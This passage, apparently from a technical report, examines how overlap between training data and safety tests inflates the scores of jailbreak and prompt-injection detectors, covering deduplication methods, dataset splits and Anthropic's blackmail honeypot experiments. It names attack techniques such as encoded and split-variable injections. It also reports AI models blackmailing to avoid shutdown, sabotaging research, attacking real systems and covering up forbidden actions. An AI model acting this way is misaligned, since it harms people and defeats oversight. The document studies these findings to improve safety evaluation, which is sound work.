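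The experiment showed that training on reworded test questions can greatly raise a model's score. After training on reworded versions of GSM8K's test problems, Llama 2 13B scored 95.3% on the originals, up from 28.7%. On MMLU, training on reworded questions and answer options for 16 passes raised its score from 54.8% to 85.9%. A developer could have run a 10-gram filter on the training data without detecting the reworded duplicates.

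#### A test on duplicates found in real data

Spiesberger and colleagues tested the methods on duplicates already in a model's training data. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for items similar to problems from two programming tests, CodeForces and MBPP. A language model then picked out the items that would teach a model how to solve a test problem. The best of the published filters they tested removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. A combination of MinHash and 13-grams removed 0.09%. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

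These figures are low partly because the definition of a duplicate is broad. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements and shared only an algorithm, which text filters aren't designed to detect. The closest equivalent in safety data may be two role-plays that use the same trick in different words. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume a test is new to the model because an n-gram check found no matches.

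The judge also made mistakes. On 190 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, it identified at least 96% of equivalent problems but missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem covered only part of the other. It also wrongly matched up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs. Because real duplicates are rare, false matches can outnumber them even at this rate. If a judge checks 5,000 pairs of which 100 are duplicates, a 5.5% error rate gives about 270 false matches, nearly three times the number of real duplicates. For this reason, the researchers had a stronger model recheck the matches.

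This method can also miss repeated requests in attack prompts. If the training data contains 300 variants of the old cook prompt, the five nearest neighbours of a new cook prompt will probably all be cook prompts, so a training prompt with the same request in a different template would not be passed to the judge. The developer can avoid this by extracting the requests and embedding them separately.

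Developers can first run the methods that need the least compute, then use the judge only on what remains. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a model for computer security, describes checking for exact and 8-gram matches, then retrieving pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.95. The report treats pairs above 0.95 as already caught by exact matching. This is a little risky, because a lightly reworded copy can score above 0.95 without being an exact match.

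### Tülu 3 and Ai2's later models

Ai2 has described its own filtering in unusual detail. For Tülu 3, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, tried matching whole texts, n-grams and embeddings, and chose n-grams. Embeddings could in principle find paraphrases, but the team had trouble telling a paraphrase from a prompt that was merely similar. They compared only the users' side of each conversation, because they often regenerated the responses. The procedure had four steps:

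1. A token in a test prompt counts as matched if it is part of an 8-gram that also appears in a given training prompt.
2. The two prompts overlap if more than 50% of the test prompt's tokens match that training prompt.
3. A training dataset is contaminated if it overlaps with more than 2% of the prompts in any test.
4. The team removes a contaminated dataset entirely, unless this significantly hurts the model. In that case they remove only the matching prompts. They always remove the whole dataset if it overlaps with a test reserved for the final evaluation.

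The safety tests included DAN prompts and another jailbreak set called JailbreakTrigger. The team listed every overlap above 5%:

| Training dataset | Safety test prompts matched | Share of dataset removed |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (GPT-4 conversations) | 54.0% of DAN, 9.0% of JailbreakTrigger | 5.4% |
| WildGuardMix | 39.7% of DAN, 19.0% of JailbreakTrigger | 1.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 8.2% of WildGuardTest, 6.3% of HarmBench | 0.7% |
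| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 90.3% of DAN, 75.0% of JailbreakTrigger, 9.4% of HarmBench | Dataset not used |

The share of a dataset that a developer removes is a poor measure of how much of the test had leaked into it. The team removed only 1.1% of WildGuardMix, but the dataset matched 39.7% of the DAN test. In the formula for the measured block rate, c is the overlapping share of the test, so c is 39.7% here.

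Most of the DAN matches are probably shared templates, because a DAN template is usually much longer than the request inside it. The HarmBench matches are more likely to be shared requests, since most HarmBench items are plain requests. Including HarmBench on the list gave the team some of the benefit of comparing requests separately from their templates, because a training prompt that contains a HarmBench request word for word matches HarmBench whatever template surrounds the request.

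The 2% limit applies to each dataset separately, so ten datasets could each match a different 2% of a test, 20% in all, and the team would remove nothing. The decision to keep part of a contaminated dataset also depended on the model's performance, so a dataset that raised scores through overlap would look worth keeping. Lambert and colleagues reserved unseen tests to check whether decisions like this had overfitted to the development tests, but none of those tests covered safety.

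*Olmo 3* describes how Ai2 applied the same 8-gram, 50% rule to all of that model's post-training data and reused Tülu 3's safety prompts. OLMo 2 also used a variant of Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, according to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026). Developers who reuse data have to check it again against each new test, because a filter run in 2024 could not have checked for matches with tests published later.

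A good rule for finding duplicates also fails if developers don't apply it to the right data. Ai2 tested Olmo 3 on a set of logic puzzles called ZebraLogic, and Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in the model's reinforcement learning data. An 8-gram search should find exact copies easily, so the mistake was probably in how Ai2 ran the filter. Ai2 has since fixed the mistake.

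### Deciding what to delete

A developer that finds a match can delete the prompt from the training data or from the test. Deleting it from the test is quicker because nobody has to retrain the model, and it is the only option for outsiders testing a finished model. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* did this when selecting its 412 WildJailbreak prompts.

Test prompts that remain after near-duplicates are removed may still be easier than they should be. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a set of murder mysteries. Accuracy on that half rose from 66% to at least 85%. It rose just as much on the other half, which had no duplicates in the training data, so deleting the duplicated half from the test would not have reduced the gain. Accuracy on a different detective test stayed flat, but this is weak evidence that the model had learned nothing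 broader, because it was close to guessing on that test.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers mixed four rewordings of each puzzle in one half of the test into 10,000 training examples. All three models still scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than they did after clean training. But the effect varies between tests. Training on exact copies of half of MBPP raised accuracy on the other half by only 2.4 points.

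WildTeaming's attacks resemble one another, like MuSR's puzzles, so deleting matches from the training data is probably safer for tests like WildJailbreak's. The training and test sets may still share a source after the matches are deleted.

#### Setting the threshold

The best threshold depends on which mistake does more harm. A false match removes one training prompt out of tens of thousands, while missed matches raise the score by an unknown amount. This is a reason to use a low threshold for safety tests and have a judge or a person check the borderline cases. The developer can also report the block rate at several thresholds. If the rate hardly changes as the filter becomes stricter, the exact threshold doesn't matter much.

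Matching settings that suit other benchmarks may not suit attack prompts. *K2-Horizon* divided each benchmark item into a question, an answer and sometimes a passage, then used decon, Ai2's newer matching tool, to remove documents that scored 0.85 or higher. A document that copies only the question gets a lower score. This makes sense for a mathematics test, where a leaked answer distorts the results most. But an attack prompt has no answer to leak, and a safeguard can learn to recognise it from the prompt alone.

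#### Translation, encoding and paraphrase

*K2-Horizon* states that its filter will not find paraphrased or translated items. Text matching also misses encoded prompts. For example, a prompt encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data with 64 characters, has no recognisable words left to match. An embedding model may not capture its meaning either.

Developers should therefore decode and translate prompts before comparing them. If they created the variants themselves, they can avoid the problem by recording which original each one came from. The engineer in the jam example could have given all 300 variants the same label, which would have removed the need to measure their similarity. For prompts from elsewhere, multilingual embeddings help with translation and a judge helps with paraphrase, but neither can be relied on to recognise a prompt that is still in cipher.

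### The cost of strict removal

Because attackers reuse public jailbreaks, a developer might object that strict removal makes the safeguard worse and the test less realistic. Deleting every DAN prompt from training to protect a DAN test may leave the released chatbot vulnerable to DAN, while deleting them from the test instead means it no longer covers one of the best-known attacks.

Some evidence suggests that removing near-duplicates can lower a model's scores. Lambert and colleagues report small drops in performance after several rounds of decontamination. The Olmo 3 team removed more than 60,000 training examples that matched DROP, a reading test, and the model's score on DROP fell substantially. *Olmo 3* acknowledges that the drop could mean either that the model had been memorising test items or that it had lost useful practice. GSM8K had also leaked completely into the training data,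 but the model did better on it after the team removed the copies. *Olmo 3* attributes this to the leaked copies having a different format from the test.

The developer doesn't have to release the same model that it tests. It can train one copy without the matching prompts, measure the block rate on that copy, and then train the release version on all the data. The extra prompts will usually make the release version a little better, so the measured rate is probably a conservative estimate of how often it blocks new attacks. A second training run is affordable for a guard model with a few billion parameters. For a large chatbot, the developer could repeat only the safety training. The developer can put the removed prompts in a separate test of known attacks, with its own block rate.

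A developer also doesn't have to remove all training data on the same subject as the evaluation. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate items most similar to MBPP problems, accuracy rose by 2.4 points, which was within the margin of error. Training on reworded duplicates raised it by 7 to 9 points. Programming problems differ from attack prompts, but the result suggests that a developer can keep most related training data without inflating the score.

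The objection still holds when the matching prompts are the developer's only examples of some attack. The copy trained without them will then do worse against that attack than the release version. The copy's block rate shows how well the safeguard handles an attack missing from its training data, so the developer needs to test the release version separately to find out how well it handles the same attack after training on it.

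## Splitting by source, attack type or date

Even after a developer removes every near-duplicate, training and test prompts can still share an author, generator or style. To separate these, the developer needs something other than a random split, which assigns each prompt to training or test individually. When prompts come in families, a random split puts members of nearly every family in both sets.

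Suppose a dataset has 20 variants of each template and a tenth of the prompts go into the test. A test prompt then has 19 siblings, and each stays out of training with a probability of about 0.1. The chance that all 19 do is 0.1¹⁹, or 10⁻¹⁹. More generally, if a share t of the prompts goes into the test and each family has m members, the chance that a test prompt has no sibling in training is

t^(m − 1)

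Small families don't help much. If prompts come in pairs, 90% of the test prompts still have their twin in training.

The solution is to put each family of related examples entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) studied classifiers that judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, using replies collected from 16 chatbots to the same questions. With a random split, a classifier could have learned which questions tend to draw harmful replies and used that on the test, so the researchers kept all replies to a question in the same set.

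### An early case in hate-speech detection

Hate speech researchers encountered this problem years ago. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) re-examined two classifiers of Twitter posts with reported F1 scores of 93% and 94%.

One team had tripled the hateful tweets to balance its dataset before splitting it. In an example with a 15% test share, Arango and colleagues calculate a 38% chance that a hateful tweet has copies in both the training and test sets. This understates the problem because it includes tweets with no copy in the test set. For a hateful tweet that is in the test set, the formula above gives a 98% chance of a copy in the training set. When Arango and colleagues split the data before copying, average F1 across the classes fell from 94.5% to 79.6%. The other team had used the whole dataset, including the test labels, to learn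 its representation of words. Correcting this lowered F1 from 93.1% to 73.1%.

Both corrected scores were still too high, because two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets. Arango and colleagues calculate that a classifier that only recognised those two users would have an F1 of 87%. When no user's tweets appeared in both the training and test sets, the classifiers scored 43.9% and 34.9%. They scored about 47% on a separate collection of tweets, so splitting by user predicted their performance on outside data much better than splitting at random.

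Splitting the data by author also gave the classifiers little variety to learn from. Arango and colleagues kept at least 85% of each class in the training set, so the two prolific users were always in it. The test therefore measured whether a classifier trained largely on two people's writing could recognise hate from others.

They then limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added 1,430 tweets from a second dataset. F1 on an author split rose to 78.4% and 75.8%. But all the added tweets were hateful, so a classifier could score higher by recognising which tweets came from the second dataset, and an author split doesn't prevent this. On the separate collection, F1 rose only to 51.6% and 54.1%.

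*All You Need Is “Love”* reproduced seven hate-speech models and found that each did well only on the type of data it was trained on. A later review, *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), recommends limiting how much each user contributes to a dataset.

### What each split tests

Each way of splitting keeps one thing off both sides and leaves others free to overlap.

| What stays on one side | What a high block rate shows | What can still overlap |
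|---|---|---|
| Template family | The safeguard blocks unfamiliar templates | Requests, authors and attack types |
| Dataset | It copes with another team's collection | Prompts that one dataset copied from another |
| Attack type | It blocks a method it has not seen | Requests, authors and writing style |
| Author | It doesn't depend on one person's habits | Public templates that many people use |
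| Date | It still works on later attacks | Old attacks that people still use |

*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test for detectors of prompt injection, keeps all paraphrases and disguised versions of an example in the same split, and publishes a checksum of each split so anyone can check whether it has changed. *DriftNet* (2026), on attacks against AI agents, uses different task templates for training and test, because a detector might otherwise recognise the task instead of the attack.

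A developer can also combine splits. *The Model's Tell* (2026) studies attacks that make a model reveal confidential text. It has separate tests for new text with familiar attack templates, familiar text with new templates, and new text with new templates. If the detector does worse on only one of these tests, that suggests which part of the prompt it had relied on.

### Holding out whole datasets

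*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested dataset splits on a combination of 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections hidden in emails or the output of software tools. Fomin ran each prompt through Llama 3.1 8B, recorded the activations at the model's last layer, and trained a simple classifier on them.

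Fomin first used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the pool into five parts at random and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the other four. The AUC was 0.996. Fomin then tested on one whole dataset at a time after training on the others, and the AUC fell to 0.912. In other words, the chance that a harmless prompt scores above a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

The official test sets that come with six of the datasets did not reveal the problem. The AUC on them was 0.997, because the training data came from the same six datasets. When Fomin left out each of the six in turn during training, accuracy on the omitted dataset was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower than on its official test set, although the two figures come from different samples.

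The gap appeared with all four language models that Fomin compared in this way and ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points of AUC. (The AUCs printed for the smallest model, 0.998 and 0.829, are actually 16.9 points apart.) Classifiers built on different models also failed on different datasets. The one built on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool output, while the one built on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

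Some of the drop in AUC may come from differences in scale between the classifiers' scores. Most of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so AUC can't be calculated for each one separately, and Fomin had to pool scores from classifiers trained on different data. If one classifier gives higher scores to everything, the pooled AUC falls even if that classifier ranks prompts well. A developer with one fixed cut-off would have the same problem on a new source, but could partly fix it by adjusting the cut-off.

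#### Cues to the dataset

When a dataset contains only malicious prompts, anything that identifies the dataset also reveals the label. Fomin trained a second classifier to predict which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations, and 96.6% of the time using those activations broken down into many separate features.

This shows that the cues exist, but not that the attack classifier relies on them. Recognising the dataset helps less when it has a reasonable mix of malicious and harmless prompts, and on five such datasets, holding out the dataset still lowered accuracy by 12.5 points. Fomin also identified 14 features that were useful only when particular datasets were in the training data. Removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin does not claim that the 14 features cause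 the gap.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* reports results for a detector that the company deepset trained on one part of its own public dataset. On the other part, the detector caught 98.3% of the attacks and flagged none of the 56 harmless prompts. Three detectors trained on other data caught between 22% and 42% of those attacks. On the paper's own test, however, deepset's detector flagged 332 of 418 harmless prompts.

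Fomin tried seven ways to make the attack classifier depend less on the dataset:

| Attempted fix | Change in accuracy on held-out datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalise features that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight each dataset by the inverse of its size | −1.0 |
| Weight each dataset by the inverse square root of its size | −0.5 |
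| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0 |
| Remove 22 dataset-dependent features (on Gemma 3 27B) | +0.7 |

None of the fixes came close to closing the gap. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the 16 directions that identify the dataset must also contain some information about whether a prompt is an attack. Fomin did not tune the fixes exhaustively, and a better method may exist. Until someone finds one, a developer has to measure the gap by holding datasets out.

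### Holding out attack types

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* compared two splits of one synthetic dataset. With a random split, the fine-tuned classifier labelled every test prompt correctly, and 70.1% of those prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. The second split withheld three types of attack from training: encoded text, instructions split across several variables, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points over three runs.

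The 75.5% is hard to interpret, because the second test mixes withheld attack types with familiar ones and harmless prompts. Flagging everything would have given an accuracy of 66.0%. The results for each attack type, from a repeat of the experiment, are more useful:

| Attack type | In training? | Test prompts | Block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction inside a document | Yes | 190 | 100% |
| Instruction after a document | Yes | 133 | 100% |
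| Instruction split across variables | No | 180 | 88.1% |
| Encoded text | No | 300 | 18.2% |
| Other languages | No | 8 | 75.0% |

The classifier blocked 100% of attacks of familiar types and about 45% of attacks of withheld types. Nearly all of this 55-point gap comes from encoded text. The classifier caught every attack of a familiar type even though the documents and attack wording were absent from training, so shared openings probably explain little of the perfect score on the random split. The larger cause seems to be that the random split contained no new types of attack.

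An attack-type split also needs harmless prompts in the same form as the attacks. As described earlier, adding 24 examples of the withheld types to training nearly closed the gap in accuracy. On another set of prompts with unfamiliar encodings, the same 24 examples raised the block rate from 23.3% to 96.0%. But the classifier had learned to block encoded text regardless of its content, so the share of harmless encoded prompts it passed fell from 92.0% to 9.3%.

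Testers can withhold an attack type only from models whose training data they control. ProtectAI v2, a public detector, caught all 300 encoded attacks in the paper's test. The paper suggests that the detector's training covered more types of attack. If so, the test measured how well it catches familiar attacks.

### The same test with and without its sources

A safeguard may score lower on a held-out source because it had relied on overlap or because the new prompts are harder. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, report results that help distinguish these explanations. They combined nine public sources into a pool of 43,523 prompts after removing duplicates. In one experiment, they split the pool at random and confirmed that no text appeared in both the training and test sets. In the other, they trained on four sources and tested on the remaining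 five, including AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT.

The test on held-out sources has 3,196 malicious prompts and only 100 harmless ones, so F1 is nearly useless. A guard that flags everything scores 0.985, and one public guard scored 0.984 while flagging all 100 harmless prompts. The block rate is more informative:

| Classifier | Random split | Test sources held out | Same test, its sources in training |
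|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.1% | 6.0% | Not reported |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 95.9% | 26.0% | Not reported |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 95.5% | 47.9% | About 94% or more |
| Gemma 2 2B | 97.1% | 66.5% | About 99% or more |

For the last column, Majhi and colleagues used the same 3,296 prompts to test models trained on the random split, which includes all nine sources. They report F1 scores of 0.969 and 0.997, and the table gives the lowest block rates consistent with those scores. Both columns use the same prompts, so the difference can't come from harder prompts.

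The comparison combines several effects of exposure, because holding out the five sources removed exact copies of test prompts, other prompts from the same sources and most plain requests from the training data. The random split put 70% of the pool into training, so most of these test prompts were probably in the training data word for word. The four training sources also consist largely of jailbreaks, while lists like AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of plain requests.

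Fomin compared holding out single datasets with holding out whole categories. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, the classifier caught 71.1% of their prompts on average. When both were held out, it caught 44.6%, apparently because training on each list had helped it catch prompts from the other. For jailbreaks and hidden injections, accuracy was lower by a point or less when the whole category was held out.

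Majhi and colleagues also tested Mamba, a small language model of a different design, which caught 97.5% of the attacks from the five held-out sources. They attribute this to its grasp of meaning. But they used one trained copy of Mamba for every test, and they don't say that they excluded the five sources from its training data, so the 97.5% figure may belong in the last column of the table.

The choice of split would also change how a developer builds its system. Majhi and colleagues designed a pipeline that screens prompts with simple rules and a lightweight classifier, and passes only uncertain cases to Mamba. On the random split, 1.9% of prompts reached Mamba, which suggests that the earlier stages can handle nearly all prompts. On the held-out sources, 20.3% of prompts reached Mamba, and the pipeline still missed 60% of the attacks, because the lightweight classifier was confident about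 most of its mistakes.

### Hidden links between sources

Some datasets include material copied from others, so splitting by dataset name doesn't guarantee separate sources. *Beyond AUROC* built its 850-request attack set from AdvBench's 520 requests and 330 from another public list. If a developer trained on that set and held out AdvBench for evaluation, every AdvBench request would be in both the training and evaluation data. Piet and colleagues found 50 prompts from the website JailbreakChat in another collection, JailbreakHub, and removed them before combining the two.

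Fomin checked for this in an appendix and found that about 10.5% of prompts had an exact duplicate in another dataset, all of them harmless. Fomin argues that removing them would widen the gap, because the duplicates make a held-out dataset more familiar. But the appendix reports only exact duplicates, so it would miss requests that had been rewritten. Fomin's collection contains both HarmBench and 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, apparently its test set, which uses HarmBench requests rewritten by WildTeaming. This overlap seems to have helped little, because HarmBench had the lowest block rate of any all-malicious dataset.

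Developers can measure the overlap between sources before choosing what to hold out. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) screened over 30 public datasets and kept 14 as candidates. For each prompt in a candidate source, it compared embeddings to find the most similar prompt in the other sources. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes another evaluation, Gate AI, that holds each dataset out and also removes duplicates across datasets.

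The language model that a guard is built on may also have been trained on the held-out data. AdvBench was public before Meta released Llama 3.1, so the Llama model that supplies activations to Fomin's classifier may have been trained on AdvBench even if the classifier was not. Date splits have the same weakness. Piet and colleagues tested their detector on jailbreaks from 2023, but they built it on Llama 3.2, which came out in 2024 and may have been trained on web pages containing those jailbreaks. If so, the detector's miss rate would have risen faster with an older base model.

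The dates can also be misleading. Piet and colleagues dated each JailbreakChat template by the day its votes peaked, so some templates were public well before they entered the dataset.

### Uncertainty from having few sources

A test on held-out sources can contain thousands of prompts and still be imprecise, because the safeguard's performance varies so much between sources. Six of Fomin's datasets contain only attacks:

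| Held-out dataset | Prompts | Block rate |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | 10,114 | 79.4% |
| LLMail | 9,998 | 71.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | 1,034 | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 42.8% |

The average of the six rates is 73%, with a standard deviation of 21 points. If the datasets were a random sample of attack sources, the 95% margin of error on that average would be

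2.57 × 21/√6 ≈ 22 points

where 2.57 is the usual multiplier for six observations. Treating all 23,120 prompts as independent would give a margin of about half a point. Fomin's interval for the AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, has the same problem, because it reflects the number of prompts and ignores the number of datasets.

A developer usually wants to know the block rate for the next source of attacks, which is harder to predict than the average. The same six rates give a range of about 59 points either side of 73%, so the rate on a seventh dataset could be anywhere from 14% to 100%. Publishing the rate for each source is therefore more honest than publishing only the average.

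### Do these splits understate performance in use?

The earlier objection that real attackers reuse known prompts applies to these splits too. The developer also trains the released safeguard on the held-out datasets and can retrain it when new attacks appear. The block rate on held-out attacks may therefore be lower than on real traffic.

This is often true. Suppose a guard performs like Gemma in the study by Majhi and colleagues, blocking 97.1% of attacks from familiar sources and 66.5% from new ones. If 90% of real attacks resemble the training data, it blocks

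0.9 × 97.1% + 0.1 × 66.5% ≈ 94.0%

The held-out rate then greatly underestimates performance on today's traffic, while the random-split rate overestimates it only slightly. But the new attacks, a tenth of the total, account for 56% of the misses. A developer that knows both rates can recalculate the result for any mix of old and new attacks, which it can't do from a random split alone. Fomin also notes that held-out datasets make a safeguard look too good if all the datasets were built in similar ways, and may make it look too bad if the held-out ones are unlike real traffic.

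A rolling date split answers the objection more directly, because it tests the safeguard on the schedule the developer actually follows. Piet and colleagues ran this kind of test in the weekly retraining described earlier. They tested each version of the detector on the following week's prompts, and together the versions missed far fewer jailbreaks than a detector trained only on the first month. Retraining with human labels for the new data gave no better results than retraining with the detector's own labels.

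This result depends heavily on the simulated traffic, which favours templates that were popular on JailbreakChat at the time. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks come from 76 templates, so each of these templates appears about 40 times on average. A detector that retrains weekly will do well if most attackers reuse popular templates in this way. The simulation also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it.

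Piet and colleagues acknowledge that retraining on the detector's own labels fails against completely new kinds of attack, such as character strings found by automated search. A detector that misses such an attack labels it harmless and then learns from that label. They therefore built a second system that looks for harmful replies, extracts the suspected template from the prompt and tries it with ten other harmful requests. This system missed more jailbreaks overall than the retrained detector, but caught some of the new kinds the detector had missed. For such attacks, the block rate on a withheld attack type is a better guide than the weekly figure, at least until someone notices the attack and adds examples to the training data.

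## Training a model on cases that resemble its behaviour tests

Most of the results so far concern single prompts that a safeguard either blocks or lets through. Developers also test how a model behaves as an agent, using tools such as email over many steps with little supervision. These tests put the model in an invented scenario where it could do something harmful. Researchers call the scenario a honeypot if they designed it to tempt the model. The misbehaviour rate is the share of runs in which the model does the harmful thing.

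A training scenario and a test scenario can overlap even if they have no sentences in common. Suppose a test puts a model in charge of the email at a jam factory. The emails show that a manager will replace the model with a rival system and has been lying about the fruit content on the labels. The test measures whether the model threatens to expose the manager. If the developer has trained the model on a scenario in which a boatyard foreman with a secret plans to switch the model off, an 8-gram search would find no match, even though the plot is the same. Like an attack template, the plot can easily be reused with different names and settings.

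A developer has to measure how far the effect of training on one plot extends to others. Plots can be similar to different degrees, so deleting matches can't remove this kind of overlap.

### Narrow habits

A model trained on the boatyard scenario might learn not to coerce people, or it might learn to avoid using secrets whenever a prompt combines a threatened shutdown with a compromising email. Either lesson fits the training examples and leads to a perfect score on the jam factory test. Distinguishing them requires a different plot, such as one where the model could meet a deadline by forging an inspection record.

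Refusals can be similarly narrow. In 2024, researchers found that some chatbots would answer a harmful request they normally refused if the user put it in the past tense. Golchin and Wetter tested chatbots in 2026 and found that their refusals still depended heavily on wording.

A developer can check whether training improved behaviour generally or only in cases resembling the tests by measuring misbehaviour in both test-like and unrelated scenarios, before and after training. Suppose the rate falls from 20% to 2% in the test-like scenarios and from 10% to 9% in the unrelated ones. Training has removed 90% of the misbehaviour in the first group and 10% in the second, so only about a ninth of the effect carried over. With 200 unrelated scenarios, even that could easily be chance, since the number of failures fell only from 20 to 18.

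### Anthropic's blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers, including its own Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this. The researchers mostly trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models were pretrained before the 2025 report, so their pretraining data could not have included descriptions of the blackmail scenario.

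The researchers began with training data very close to the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. The average misbehaviour rate over three honeypot tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

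The researchers got better answers by giving the model extra instructions while it wrote them, such as being open about its uncertainty and working within established rules. They deleted these instructions before training. The new answers discussed the ethics of the situation more, whereas many of the old ones had ignored the harmful option. Training on the new answers lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data lowered it to about 1%.

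The researchers then built a dataset that looked much less like the test. In these conversations, a user faces the ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice. One user, who protects a power grid from cyberattacks, asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. The model never has to act, and it has no secret to exploit. Claude drafted an answer to each question, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave.

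| Training data added to Sonnet 4 | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, bad choices filtered out | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, better-reasoned answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | Not reported | 19% |
| Advice to users, with the final rewrite | 3 million | About 1% |

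The advice data matched the best test-like data with about 1/28 as many tokens, but being unlike the test was not enough to make it effective. Without the final rewrite, the advice data left the rate at 19%, even though Claude had written the answers with extra instructions. Test-like data also written with extra instructions but not rewritten lowered the rate to about 3%. Resemblance to the test therefore probably helped the score, though the two datasets also differed in size and in the instructions used.

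#### Results on a separate audit

In an automated audit that covers a broader range of misbehaviour, Kutasov and colleagues found no reduction from training on test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, ahead of the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. A developer who looked only at the honeypots would have rated the advice model and the 85-million-token model about equal.

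Something similar seems to have happened in released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which had no such training. These models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment on Sonnet 4. Kutasov and colleagues say Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models Anthropic trained on this kind of data.

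They still consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak. The blackmail test is different because Anthropic uses it to detect a much broader failure. Training on similar scenarios can stop the blackmail but leave most of that failure in place and harder to find.

The advice data was not fully independent of the test either. The process for writing it began with a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. The researchers also compared many versions of their datasets on the honeypots, an overlap listed earlier as choices based on test results. Such choices could make the 1% figure underestimate the rate on a new honeypot, which is one reason the audit is better evidence of a general improvement.

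#### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text with no demonstrations of the assistant at work. Some of it was blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts discussing the constitution, and the rest was fiction about AIs that behave well. They suspected that a model with too little relevant safety training falls back on what it learned about AI characters in pretraining, including from science fiction. In support of this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the sabotage tests when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

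Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents lowered misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, even though the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers don't know which features of the stories mattered, and they think any collection of stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

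The 19% in this experiment does not show that documents work worse than advice, because it measures only blackmail and the models started from a much higher rate, having received only general chat training after the documents. The two methods can also be combined. In a separate experiment on a small Claude model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

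Kutasov and colleagues also modified existing reinforcement learning tasks, in which a user makes a harmful request, without adding new requests. They added descriptions of tools and made the instructions longer and more varied. The model never needed the tools, but its honeypot scores improved faster. The researchers credit the variety of the data. The original tasks did not involve tools, so adding them may also have helped by making the tasks more like the honeypots, which do.

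#### How often training carries over

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes continuing problems with Claude and other AI systems, which have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey says Anthropic increasingly needs to study what happens inside its models, partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. The incidents suggest that safety training has not carried over to every real situation, but they don't show which part of the training fell short.

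Kutasov and colleagues' best methods also worked on the audit, but the researchers first had to discard or improve several others. Even after training on the constitution, their models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. This difference remained in Opus 4.5.

New scenarios also continue to reveal new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four kinds of misconduct by recent models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A low blackmail rate would not have predicted these failures. But the failures don't show that training on blackmail scenarios produced a narrow habit, because a model with no such training could fail in the same ways.

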